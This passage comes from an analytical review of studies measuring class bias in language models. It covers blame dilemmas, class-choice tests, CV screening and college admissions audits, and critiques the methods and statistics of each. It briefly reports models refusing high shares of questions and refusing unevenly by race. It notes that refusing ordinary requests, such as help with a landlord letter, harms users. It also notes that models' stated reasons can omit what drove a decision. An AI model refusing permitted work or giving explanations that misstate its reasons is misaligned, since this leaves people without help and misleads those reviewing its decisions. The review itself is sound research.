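| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen | 0.087 | 0.229 |
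| GPT-4o mini | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.017 | 0.000 |

Each score implies a range for the model's error rate. When the evidence is missing, every wrong answer is one of two kinds, so the difference between their rates can't exceed the total error rate. The score must therefore lie between the error rate and 1.41 times the error rate. Llama 3.1 Instruct's score of 0.602 means that it named someone without evidence in 43% to 60% of the class questions. Gemini, which dates from roughly the same period, scored 0.017, which means that it did so in fewer than 2%.

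The second Llama model is a modified version of the first that its maker describes as uncensored. The two scored nearly the same, which suggests that any safety training the original had did little to reduce this kind of prejudice in Spanish. Robles and colleagues also asked some questions in both Spanish and English. On these questions, which covered gender, race and class together, the two Llama models' scores were about 1.5 times as high in Spanish as in English. When questions included the evidence needed to answer them, both Llama models improved greatly. DeepSeek's model got worse, but its score of 0.229 may come largely from answering "not enough information" when the answer was plain, so it does not establish a bias against the poor.

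### Who is in the wrong

SilverSpoon's dilemmas test whom a model blames by having it say which of two people is in the wrong. In one, a mother short of money steals nutritional supplements for her malnourished child and the pharmacist catches her. In another, a homeless man shelters in a bookshop during a winter storm and the owner calls the police.

To make the dilemmas, Singh and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 1,000 harsh things that underprivileged people might do. Software produced another 2,000 by replacing words with synonyms, so the set of 3,000 contains only 1,000 different situations. GPT-4 sided with the poor person in 157 of the 3,000 cases, or 5%. Yi-6B, a much smaller model, did so in 1,883, or 63%. Singh and colleagues conclude that most language models are "unable to exhibit any empathy" for poor people in difficulty.

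The dilemmas can't support that conclusion, because the person who breaks the rule is poor in every one. A model that sides against anyone who breaks a rule would give the same answers as one that is biased against the poor. The missing control is a dilemma in which a well-paid consultant steals the same supplements from the same pharmacy. If GPT-4 sided with the poor mother in 5% of cases and with the consultant in 1%, that would be a sign of leniency towards the poor. If it sided with the consultant in 20%, that would be a sign of prejudice against them.

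Even with this control, equal treatment might not be the right result, because many people think hunger partly excuses stealing food and would want the model to be more lenient with the mother than with the consultant.

The comparison between the two models is also unreliable. Singh and colleagues used a different prompt for the other models because the GPT-4 prompt did not work with them. Many of Yi-6B's answers were incoherent, and its verdicts matched the human annotators' barely better than chance, so its 63% may reflect little sympathy. GPT-4 also classified each answer as "supporting the socioeconomically underprivileged" or "otherwise", and an answer that blamed neither person would presumably have counted as "otherwise". The later version of the paper repeats the count of 157 but calls the model GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in different places.

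The human answers are more surprising. Four people judged the dilemmas in the paper's first version and six in the later one, three from each end of the socioeconomic scale. The upper group earned over $200,000 a year and came from well-off families, while the lower group earned under $40,000 and came from poor ones. The richer annotators sided with the poor person in 46.67% of cases and the poorer annotators in 36.30%, which goes against the paper's starting assumption that privilege makes people less sympathetic. Perhaps people who have been poor without stealing judge those who steal more severely, or perhaps people find it easier to be lenient when shoplifting doesn't affect them. Agreement within each group was high, with a Cohen's kappa of almost 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but three people per group are too few to show whether the difference comes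 from class or from the individuals.

GPT-4o agreed with 64.7% of the poorer group's verdicts and 57.5% of the richer group's, but most of this difference is an artefact. A model that always blamed the poor person would agree with the poorer annotators in 63.7% of cases and the richer ones in 53.3%, because the poorer annotators blamed the poor person more often. A model that shares poor people's opinions therefore may not treat them kindly. The same caution applies to Elle's finding that, when compared with American opinion surveys, the seven reward models' preferences best matched those of people from the South with less formal education.

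Despite these objections, GPT-4 was a much stricter judge of these dilemmas than the six human annotators. Both judged the same situations, and GPT-4 sided with the poor person 5% of the time, compared with 36% and 47% for the two groups of annotators. Nobody measured whether it was stricter with poor people in particular.

SilverSpoon also concerns blame for an act, such as theft, rather than blame for being poor, which largely determines how much sympathy people have for the poor. SESGO comes closer by including the saying that the poor choose to be poor, but its questions are still about particular incidents. A more direct test would describe two people with the same low income, one laid off when a factory closed and one with no stated reason, and ask the model to explain why each is poor.

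### Choosing between two classes

SocioEval, the test by Kumar and colleagues that names class outright, drops the story and asks the model to choose between two classes. It has 40 question templates, some about an advantage, such as being hired, and others about a disadvantage, such as being suspected. Each template is used with every pairing of four labels (working class, middle class, upper-middle class and upper class), which makes 240 questions. Two annotators read each answer from 13 models. They counted an answer as biased if the model picked a class, repeated a stereotype or treated class as a sign of ability, and as unbiased if it refused, criticised the stereotype or insisted on judging people by merit.

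Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share of biased answers, at 1 of 240 (0.42%), and Mistral Small had the highest, at 81 of 240 (33.75%). OpenAI's two models scored between 5% and 7%, and the models with downloadable weights that Kumar and colleagues group as open-source ranged from 5% to 21%.

Bias also varied with the subject of the question. Models gave biased answers to 25.13% of questions about lifestyle and 21.39% of those about urban and rural backgrounds, but to only 2.31% of those about education and 0.26% of those about crime. The figure for crime is striking because the idea that poor people are criminals is among the oldest stereotypes about them. Developers may have trained models hardest against the most notorious prejudices and neglected those about clothes and manners. The wording of the questions could also explain some of the difference. A model asked whom to hire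 based on first impressions of clothing is already being instructed to judge by appearance, and if it answers "the upper-class person", it may be predicting what clients would think.

Kumar and colleagues never report which class the models favoured, and the bias rate doesn't show it. A model that always hired the working-class candidate would score as badly as one that always hired the upper-class candidate. Some of the audits of real decisions find models favouring poorer people, so any claim that the poor lose out needs separate evidence.

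The results by class pair give another reason for doubt, because the highest reported rate, 18.92%, is for upper class against upper-middle class, which are neighbours. Upper class against working class, the widest gap in the set, produced 10.58%, and working class against middle class 7.31%. This contradicts the claim by Kumar and colleagues that extreme pairs produce the most bias because stereotypes are stronger between distant classes. A simpler explanation is that models choose more freely when neither person is disadvantaged and refuse more often when one is. In that case, much of the bias SocioEval detects is a willingness to rank two comfortable groups. The 18.92% figure could also be an error, because 40 templates and 13 models give 520 answers for each pair, and no whole number out of 520 comes to 18.92%.

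Counting refusals as unbiased also affects the models' ranking, since Anthropic's refused more than 80% of the questions and Mistral's fewer than 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave biased answers to 1.67% of the questions, or 4 out of 240. If it refused more than 80%, it answered fewer than 48, so more than 8% of its answers were biased. The same calculation gives between 34% and 42% for Mistral Small. Mistral Small still does much worse, but its rate of bias is at most 5 times Claude's when refusals are excluded, compared with about 20 times when they are counted.

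Declining is often the best response to these particular questions, since class is no basis for hiring anyone. In other contexts, a refusal may do harm. If a user says she lives on benefits and asks for help with a letter to her landlord, a model that declines because the request mentions poverty leaves her worse off.

Refusals can also discriminate. When Wang and colleagues requested descriptions of people by racial label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of the prompts about White people, 50% of those about Black people, 48% of those about Asian people and 4% of those about Hispanic people. The refusals for Black people were all for men, and those for Asian people were all for women. A score that treats every refusal as fair would count this as good behaviour. The uneven refusals also distort the remaining answers. The 42% of Black people whom the model placed in the upper class were all women,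 because it had refused to describe any Black men.

Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing for AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in finding that models need it. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, and a repeat could easily fix its main weaknesses. Publishing how often each model refused for each pair of classes, and which class it chose when it did not refuse, would show whether the models disfavor the poor. This would require no new questions, because the 3,120 existing answers already include those choices.

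## Hiring: how models read class signals in a CV

Most tests of language models as CV screeners use a name to signal race or gender, and very few vary class. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compares nine earlier studies, none of which set out to vary class. Seven changed the applicant's name, one added disability-related items, and one stated nationality and gender.

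Class can affect the results of such studies anyway, because a name suggests education and income as well as race. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and ended each version with a clause about the applicant's affiliations. The clause for White applicants mentioned a university alumni network, which is also a class signal, so any advantage for those versions could come from the network as well as from race. Nearly all the CVs replace employers' names with "Company Name", which hides whether an applicant spent the summer working at an investment bank or a supermarket.

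### Audits that vary class itself

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of class in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. They made ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, choose between two equally qualified candidates, one from an elite background and one from a working-class background, with no option to call a tie. The models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, a gap of (5 − 273) ÷ 278, or −96 percentage points.

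The evidence is thin. Only about a hundred of the 278 decisions were distinct, because Guey and colleagues asked each question three times with the models' randomness turned off. They also wrote the hiring questions themselves instead of using an established test.

A forced choice can also make a trivial preference look large. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, showed this with CVs containing cues to Australian applicants' ethnic background. When they forbade ties, the nine models selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, below the 0.8 that American auditors conventionally treat as a warning sign. Much of this gap arose because models picked whichever CV they read first. The apparent discrimination disappeared when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, and seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal.

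The question format probably does not explain all of Guey and colleagues' result. When they used the same kind of question to compare a younger and an older candidate, the models favoured the younger one, so they do not always favour the disadvantaged candidate when they have to choose. These models probably prefer a working-class candidate when everything else is equal, but the test cannot measure how strong that preference is compared with, say, an extra year of experience.

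When the same models wrote freely, the characters they invented were mildly consistent with class stereotypes, scoring +0.30, whereas their answers to the hiring questions went against those stereotypes, scoring −0.96 on the same scale. Guey and colleagues found a similar split for gender, with models favouring women in forced choices but following male stereotypes in open-ended text. A recruiter who asks a model to pick a candidate may therefore get a different bias from one who asks it to describe the ideal candidate.

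The models were also more willing to judge people by class than by age or gender. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all the hiring questions about gender and 83% of those about age, but only 8% of those about class. GPT-5.2 declined to choose by age but answered questions about class normally.

Surnames signal class less openly. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Algorithmic Inheritance*, had GPT-4o mini rate 600 American and Thai surnames from 0 to 10 on qualities such as intelligence and on suitability for various jobs. The elite names came from Forbes rich lists, prominent American dynasties and Thai families whose names the crown had granted. Thailand is a useful comparison because a 1913 law requires every family to have its own surname, so a Thai surname points to one lineage.

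American dynastic surnames raised the model's rating of a person's wealth by 2.25 points over common surnames, and rich-list surnames raised it by 1.93. Both also raised perceived intelligence, by 0.39 and 0.63 points. But they lowered ratings of candidates for entry-level jobs by 0.57 and 0.51 points. In Thailand, royally granted names raised ratings for executive jobs by 0.14 points. One explanation is that the model, like a human recruiter, treats heirs as unlikely to want a junior post.

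Elite surnames are also rare, so some of the entry-level penalty may be due to the names being unfamiliar and have little to do with wealth. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested altered spellings of the elite names, which sound similar but do not belong to the famous families. In the American sample, these variants tended to lower ratings for both entry-level and executive jobs.

Most of the surname effects disappeared when the prompt included the candidate's qualifications, though some remained for candidates with weak credentials. Since every CV lists qualifications, a surname probably matters less in ordinary screening than it did in these ratings, and matters most for applicants with weak credentials.

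Parents' education is a more direct signal of class background, but the closest test of it involved students rather than job applicants. *FairCoder* (2025) gave models programming tasks that involved scoring candidates. Every model gave higher scores to students whose parents held advanced degrees than to first-generation students. Most also favoured students from high-income families, although GPT-4o was more balanced on income. Guey and colleagues found the opposite when they made models choose between two people. Writing a general scoring rule may draw out associations that models suppress when the choice is openly about class.

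Evidence on employment gaps is weaker still. *BiasLab* (2026), a questionnaire by the same researchers as Guey's audit, asked ten models whether a candidate with a gap performs as well as one without. All ten leaned towards yes overall, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B mildly rejected that statement and also rejected its opposite, so their answers depended partly on the wording. A model's general opinion may not predict how it scores a CV with two years missing. A gap is also an ambiguous class signal, because it could mean redundancy, illness, childcare or a long trip abroad.

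### The elite degree as a qualification and a class signal

Researchers have paid more attention to university prestige. Gupta and Ranjan's *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024) concluded that models favour a few elite universities for important jobs in technology. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72.45% of the models' suggestions in Gupta and Ranjan's study were top-ranked universities, which account for 8.56% of real enrolment. This shows that the models associate good jobs with elite universities, but not how they would score an actual applicant from another university.

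In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) altered real CVs by varying the applicant's name and replacing the university with an Ivy League university, a historically Black college, a women's college or a lesser-known college. They used 400 pairs of CVs and job descriptions from 40 occupational groups and had 12 models score each match from 1 to 10. Recent models showed little bias by gender or race, but bias by university persisted. In Llama 3.1, it appeared in 40% of occupations, double the earlier level.

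Those percentages show how often Iso and colleagues detected a difference, but the differences were small. For Llama 3.1, the average effects they list are all below 0.035 points on the ten-point scale. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out in an average and the statistical method pulls estimates towards zero.

The list also compares the Ivy League only with historically Black colleges and women's colleges, a contrast that reflects race and gender more than class. A degree from Wellesley, a women's college, hardly suggests a poor family. The most important comparison for class is between the Ivy League and lesser-known colleges.

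*Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, presented at a conference in August 2026, is a much larger audit. The researchers invented candidates for 385,395 Chinese job advertisements, varied their gender, grades and university prestige independently, and had several models select and rank them. An elite degree helped, but it helped women less than men (interaction coefficient −0.066). Women also had 35% lower odds of selection and gained less from high grades.

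If the coefficient is in log odds, as the 35% figure suggests, the odds multiplier for an elite degree was about 6% smaller for women (e^−0.066 ≈ 0.94). If the degree doubled a man's odds of selection, for example, it would multiply a woman's by about 1.87. This modest difference is in the same direction as Rivera and Tilcsik's finding that class signals helped men but not women at law firms.

Even a strong preference for graduates of elite universities would not prove that a model has a class bias. An elite degree is a qualification, because the university chose the student from strong competition and then taught them. It is also a class signal, because children from rich families are more likely to get in. Two applicants of equal ability may hold very different degrees because one had private tutors and the other had to live at home and attend the nearest college.

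Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, propose a way to separate the legitimate part of a gap from the rest. They generated 60,884 CVs from American population statistics and divided the difference in scores between two groups into three parts:

total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are name and address. Under US discrimination law, an employer may be able to justify a gap that comes from job-related qualifications, but not one that comes from using a name or address as a proxy for race or sex. Dividing the gap can also reveal bias that doesn't show in the total. In 6 of 120 tests covering gender and race, the total was close to zero only because the direct and indirect effects cancelled out.

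This method works less well for class because education is part of socioeconomic status. If an auditor counts every effect of education as legitimate, a model that marks down all applicants from ordinary universities will appear to show no class bias. *PopResume* could not detect such a model in any case, because its universities are fictional and its addresses give only the state.

Research on whether models choose the right candidate suggests a better test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the attributes on a CV into those that are relevant to the job and those that are not. A valid screener prefers a candidate who has all of another candidate's relevant attributes plus at least one more (criterion validity), and calls a tie when two candidates differ only in irrelevant attributes (discriminant validity). The division assumes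 that each attribute is either relevant or irrelevant, but an elite degree is partly both.

An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the university the same. Both CVs would show the same elite degree, grades and jobs, but one would list the polo club and the other a society for first-generation students. A consistent preference could reflect class or something else about the two activities, so the auditor should repeat the test with other signals. Adding a second pair from a lesser-known university would show whether class matters more when the degree is less impressive. The scores below are invented for illustration.

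| | High-status activities | Low-status activities |
|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 84 | 81 |
| Lesser-known university | 76 | 73 |

Here the activities add 3 points and the university adds 8. The 3 points are hard to defend. The 8 points still mix qualification with class, so the next step is to give all the candidates the same excellent result on a test of the work itself. If the university then adds only 2 points, the model was mostly using it to guess at ability, which the test now measures. If it still adds 8, the model is rewarding the name for some other reason. That reason could be legitimate if graduates of the elite university do better at the job than others with the same test result, but an employer would need performance records to show it.

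The audit also needs a check that the model reads CVs properly, since a screener that ignores most of the page will look fair. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) criticises earlier audits because they rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all. Castleman and colleagues provide part of such a check with their unequal pairs. They removed required skills from a CV or added preferred ones, then tested whether models chose the stronger candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs, but several other models scored below 95%. Models also often failed to declare a tie between equally qualified candidates.

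### What anonymised CVs still reveal

Some employers try to prevent bias by removing names and other personal details from CVs. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how much information remains. They wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 more versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The skills and work history stayed the same in every version of a CV.

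Models could still identify the intended ethnicity and gender, with scores of at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Languages indicated ethnicity, while activities and hobbies indicated gender. Across 18 models, CVs with Chinese and Caucasian male markers tended to do best, and those with Malay and Indian female markers worst.

In one part of the study, each model scored the CVs separately, and Tan and colleagues recorded how often each group received the top score for a job. The best and worst groups differed by about 6 percentage points on average. But the average group received the top score for only about 30% of jobs, when identical qualifications should have made every version tie for first place. Most of the departure from fair treatment therefore affected all the groups. Small changes in score, whatever their cause, were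 enough to keep an equally qualified applicant off the shortlist.

Tan and colleagues did not measure class, but their design suggests that class signals would be hard to remove from a CV. To make each CV neutral, they deleted the whole section on languages and interests, because almost any hobby or activity carries some ethnic, cultural or socioeconomic association. Some of the gaps they attribute to ethnicity could also involve class, since a reader may associate certain activities with richer families.

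In a follow-up, Chen and Xiao gave every applicant the same language, English. Models still identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases from the descriptions of community work and interests. They always succeeded when the clues were obvious. With faint clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Software can easily delete a language field, but clues spread through ordinary sentences are harder to remove without losing useful information.

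In Chen and Xiao's tests, models' decisions did not noticeably change when they recognised an applicant's background. When models scored CVs one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* concludes that masking demographic information can help reduce unfair treatment. This fits with the other two studies, because hiding a name can remove the strongest clue even if weaker ones remain.

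Anonymising CVs is likely to be less effective against class bias. An employer can hide a name and address without losing anything relevant to the job, but an applicant's schools, universities and past employers reveal class and are also part of their qualifications. The writing may also reveal class, for instance through dialect.

Asking a model to explain its decision was no substitute for removing class clues from the CV. Tan and colleagues found that requiring a short explanation before the decision slightly increased the average difference between groups, although some models improved.

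### Whether findings on race carry over to class

The clearest evidence of change between releases concerns race. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of a large correspondence study of American employers. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models then decided, with a single "yes" or "no", whether to call each applicant.

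The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points among the human employers. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results were no longer significant after correction for testing many models, and the other four showed no clear difference. The OpenAI and Meta models in the table show the change. A positive gap means White names received more calls.

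| Model | Release | Gap (percentage points) | Clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | No |

The results for gender changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes separate experiments in which models also rated women and people of colour above White men.

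Only one of the models Gao and colleagues tested dates from 2023, so the idea that bias reversed between generations depends heavily on that model. Iso and colleagues found no clear racial bias in the same model, but the two results may not conflict. Gao and colleagues compared 24,024 pairs, enough to detect a gap of two points, while Iso and colleagues used far fewer CVs and a method that discards small effects. The finding that newer models do not favour White names is more secure because it holds across models from eight developers.

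The direction of a bias can also depend on the model's task. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries, and in every test the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version of a CV. Some of this difference came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones adjectives such as "empathetic". But in some tests, the estimate for men was still higher when only the name, title and pronouns differed. A model could therefore call more women for interview and suggest lower pay for them. An audit of class bias that counted only interviews would miss any similar pay gap for working-class applicants.

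Gao and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage first pushed models towards favouring minority applicants and then towards neutrality. If so, the change may not extend to class. Developers have had years of published research on Black and White names to train and test against, but no comparable research on class signals such as polo and pick-up soccer. Guey and colleagues chose class for their audit partly because they believed safety training had affected class bias much less than racial bias.

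Guey and colleagues' own hiring result complicates this argument, since their models favoured working-class candidates far more strongly than Gao and colleagues' models favoured Black ones. But the two effect sizes are not comparable, because Gao and colleagues' models judged applicants one at a time and could accept or reject both, whereas Guey and colleagues' models had to choose between two equal candidates. The evidence from elite surnames and universities is also less favourable to poorer applicants. Models may correct for class when a question makes it obvious but still reward high class when a respected name or university signals it. Repeating Gao and colleagues' design on several generations of models, with the names held constant and the class signals varied, would be a direct check.

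Litigation gives developers more reason to check for bias by race, sex and age than by class. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face a collective lawsuit over its screening software, which nearly all Fortune 500 companies use. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

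## College admissions: an audit in which poorer applicants did better

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) sent about five million requests to four models and found that the models favoured poorer applicants, often heavily, over richer ones with similar records. This may be what a college wants, because American colleges, unlike most employers, openly consider an applicant's circumstances. Many practise holistic review, which means weighing academic, non-academic and contextual factors together for each applicant, according to the College Board, which runs the SAT entrance test.

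### Thirty thousand invented applicants

Real applications are confidential, so the researchers invented 30,000 applicants, based mainly on 2018 to 2022 statistics from the Common App, an application system that many American colleges share. A program first gave each applicant a family income, with every fifth of the American income distribution equally likely. It then generated the other details to match their known relationship with income. The target correlation with income was about 0.4 for SAT scores and about 0.15 for grade point average (GPA). Richer applicants more often went to private schools and reported more activities, leadership roles and awards. Poorer applicants were more likely to qualify for an application fee waiver and to be first-generation students, the first in their family to go to college. Half the applicants had a ZIP code from their own income fifth, and the rest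 had one from a different fifth.

The models never saw the family income. They saw GPA, SAT score, three counts (activities, leadership roles and awards), first-generation status, fee-waiver eligibility, type of high school and ZIP code. To compare applicants with similar records, Nghiem and colleagues put the academic details on a common scale and combined them:

performance = 0.35 × (GPA + SAT) + 0.2 × activities + 0.1 × leadership + 0.1 × awards

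A second index ranked applicants by SES. It weighted ZIP-code income at about 0.35, fee-waiver and first-generation status at 0.25 each, and school type at 0.15, based on how closely each tracked family income. The researchers divided both indices into fifths. The "poorest fifth" in their results is therefore the fifth with the strongest signs of low SES, which is not quite the fifth with the lowest incomes.

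The applicants applied to 60 real colleges, 20 in each of three tiers. The most selective tier accepts under 15% of applicants and includes Harvard and Amherst. The middle tier accepts 15% to 30%, and the least selective 30% to 50%. Each prompt cast the model as a member of a named college's admissions committee and gave either the college's exact acceptance rate or its tier's range.

In the first mode, the models replied only "admit" or "reject". With 10,000 applicants per college, four models and two versions of the prompt, this came to 4.8 million decisions. In the second mode, the models wrote up to five sentences of reasons before deciding. This mode used a tenth of the sample, about 240,000 requests, and its prompts never included the exact acceptance rate.

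### How much the poorer applicants gained

Two of the models performed poorly at the admissions task. Mistral admitted over 40% of applicants at the most selective colleges, while Llama rejected almost everyone at all 60 colleges when it gave no reasons. The table covers only the other three models' decisions at the most selective colleges, for applicants in the top fifth for performance.

| Model | Acceptance rate in prompt | Admitted, poorest fifth | Admitted, richest fifth | Gap (percentage points) |
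|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Range | 62% | 39% | −23 |
| Gemma | Exact | 27% | 6% | −21 |
| Mistral | Range | 91% | 73% | −18 |
| Mistral | Exact | 89% | 67% | −22 |
| Qwen | Range | 45% | 7% | −38 |
| Qwen | Exact | 40% | 13% | −27 |

Nghiem and colleagues highlight Gemma's 27% admission rate for poorer applicants, which is more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the richest fifth. The ratio was 1.6 when the prompt gave a range instead of the exact acceptance rate, although the gap in percentage points was slightly larger. With the exact rate, Gemma admitted fewer applicants from both groups, which raised the ratio.

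Qwen favored poorer applicants most strongly. Given only the range, it admitted 17% of applicants from the poorest fifth whose performance was in the second-lowest fifth, but 7% of top-performing applicants from the richest fifth.

### Hardship labels and neighbourhoods

The researchers used a regression to estimate how each detail affected the models' decisions, holding the others constant. The table gives the odds ratios for decisions without reasons. The first figure in each cell is for prompts with the range, and the second is for prompts with the exact rate.

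| Change in the application | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies for a fee waiver | 2.25 / 4.15 | 2.04 / 2.42 | 1.86 / 1.59 |
| First-generation student | 1.89 / 3.12 | 5.75 / 5.97 | 10.30 / 6.96 |
| ZIP code one income fifth higher | 1.06 / 1.08 | 1.04 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Public instead of private school | 0.95 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Performance one fifth higher | 2.73 / 2.79 | 2.94 / 2.72 | 2.45 / 2.85 |

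According to the paper's text, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87 when the prompt left out the exact rate. The paper's table has no fee-waiver figure above 2.25 for those prompts, so 5.87 is probably an error.

The two explicit signs of hardship helped applicants a great deal. The indirect signals had a weak effect in the opposite direction, favouring applicants from richer neighbourhoods and private schools. The neighbourhood effect compounds because odds ratios multiply. Moving from a ZIP code in the poorest fifth to one in the richest takes four steps, so the lowest estimate, 1.03 per step, gives a 13% increase in the odds (1.03⁴ ≈ 1.13), and the highest, 1.08, gives a 36% increase (1.08⁴ ≈ 1.36). The paper gets 12% to 32% because it adds the steps instead of multiplying them.

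Even the highest estimate, 1.36, is small compared with the effects of the labels. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.36 gives 0.34, or a chance of about 25%. Gemma's highest fee-waiver ratio, 4.15, would raise the same applicant's chance to 51%, and adding first-generation status would raise it to 76%.

The contrast may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to use only what the application stated and not to infer anything. A fee waiver is direct evidence of financial need, but a model has to infer need from a ZIP code, and small models may not know the area well enough to do so. In Wong's medical test, only one of the models reliably changed its advice based on a ZIP code alone.

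The slight preference for richer neighbourhoods may only reflect differences in applicants' records. The researchers compared different applicants, so this was not a counterfactual audit. Their regression controlled for performance only by fifths, and within each fifth the richer applicants probably had slightly better records.

Applicants in the same fifth for performance can still differ considerably. In two of the paper's examples, both from the second-lowest fifth, the poorer applicant has a GPA of 4.17, an SAT score of 1247 and one activity, while the richer one has a GPA of 3.73, an SAT score of 1139 and four activities. A model that gives grades more weight than the index does would prefer the poorer applicant on academic grounds. This probably explains little of the effect of the labels, though. ZIP code is more closely correlated with family income than either label is in these data,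 so any advantage from poorer applicants' better grades should have appeared in the ZIP code results too.

### Whether giving reasons strengthens the preference

According to the abstract, asking for reasons "amplifies" the models' preference for poorer applicants, but according to the body of the paper, it generally reduces the odds ratios for hardship. Of the six ratios that can be compared, four fell and two rose. The ratio for first-generation status fell in all three models, most sharply in Mistral, from 5.75 to 3.54. The ratio for a fee waiver rose in Gemma (2.25 to 3.67) and Qwen (1.86 to 2.10).

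Academic performance helps reconcile the two claims, because its influence also fell in Mistral and Qwen. When Mistral gave no reasons, the two hardship labels together multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by 2.04 × 5.75 ≈ 11.7. Moving up one fifth in academic performance multiplied them by 2.94. The labels therefore had the same effect as moving up about ln 11.7 ÷ ln 2.94 ≈ 2.3 fifths. The table repeats this calculation for each model, using the paper's odds ratios.

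| Model | Odds ratio for both labels, without reasons | With reasons | Worth in fifths of performance, without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4.3 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral | 11.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen | 19.2 | 15.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Hardship became more influential relative to grades and activities in all three models, even where its odds ratio fell. In Mistral, the college's selectivity also became less influential, which suggests that the model's decisions became less predictable overall.

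The abstract's wording seems to be based mainly on other evidence. The researchers checked which decisions changed when the same applicant was evaluated in both modes. Poorer applicants were more likely to switch from rejection to admission, and in every model except Gemma, richer applicants tended to be more likely to switch from admission to rejection. Llama began admitting plausible numbers of applicants and showed the same preference as the other models. But changed decisions are an uncertain measure, because decisions about borderline applicants will change most often whatever the reason.

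GPT-4o mini also classified 60,000 of the explanations by how they used each detail. Of these, 66.8% mentioned first-generation status and 43.9% mentioned fee waivers, compared with 10.6% for school type and 5.1% for ZIP code. For admitted applicants with the weakest records, between 50% (Gemma) and 82% (Qwen) of the explanations used hardship to excuse the record. For similar applicants whom the models rejected, 15% to 39% did.

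A stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other models on 1,500 invented college applications, changing one attribute at a time. Several models admitted women or minority applicants 3 to 6 percentage points more often, usually without citing gender or race. If models can omit a factor that affected a decision, they can also cite one that didn't. "Amplifies" therefore fairly describes how the models justified their decisions and how much weight hardship carried relative to performance, but the regression does not show that giving reasons generally raised poorer applicants' odds.

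### Bias, fair allowance or unfairness to richer applicants

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether or not the shift is fair, so by their definition these models are biased in favor of poorer applicants. Tonneau and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the shift is a bias only if hardship should make no difference to the decision. Many people think it should make a difference in college admissions.

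The argument for an allowance is that the same score can represent different achievements. A student who scored 1300 on the SAT after a year of private tuition had more help than one who scored 1300 while working evenings at a supermarket. Colleges accept some version of this argument. The 50 sampled colleges that report how they treat first-generation status all say they at least consider it, and six call it important.

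Real admissions favour the rich, so a model that favours poorer applicants might offset an existing advantage. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023), as reported by Higher Ed Dive, found that applicants from the richest 1% of families are more than twice as likely to get into the most prestigious private colleges as low- and moderate-income applicants with equivalent test scores. It also found that the three factors behind this advantage do not predict success after college. Conversable Economist's *How selective universities can increase socioeconomic diversity* (2026) notes that these colleges would admit fewer very rich students if they considered only SAT scores.

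Nghiem and colleagues call the models' preference a stark contrast to real admissions, but the applications they used left out some of the advantages that rich applicants have. For example, the applications didn't include whether a parent had attended the college, so the models could not favour the children of alumni. Chetty and colleagues also found that test scores and academic credentials strongly predict later success, so a college that follows Qwen in passing over its strongest applicants may lose some of its most promising students.

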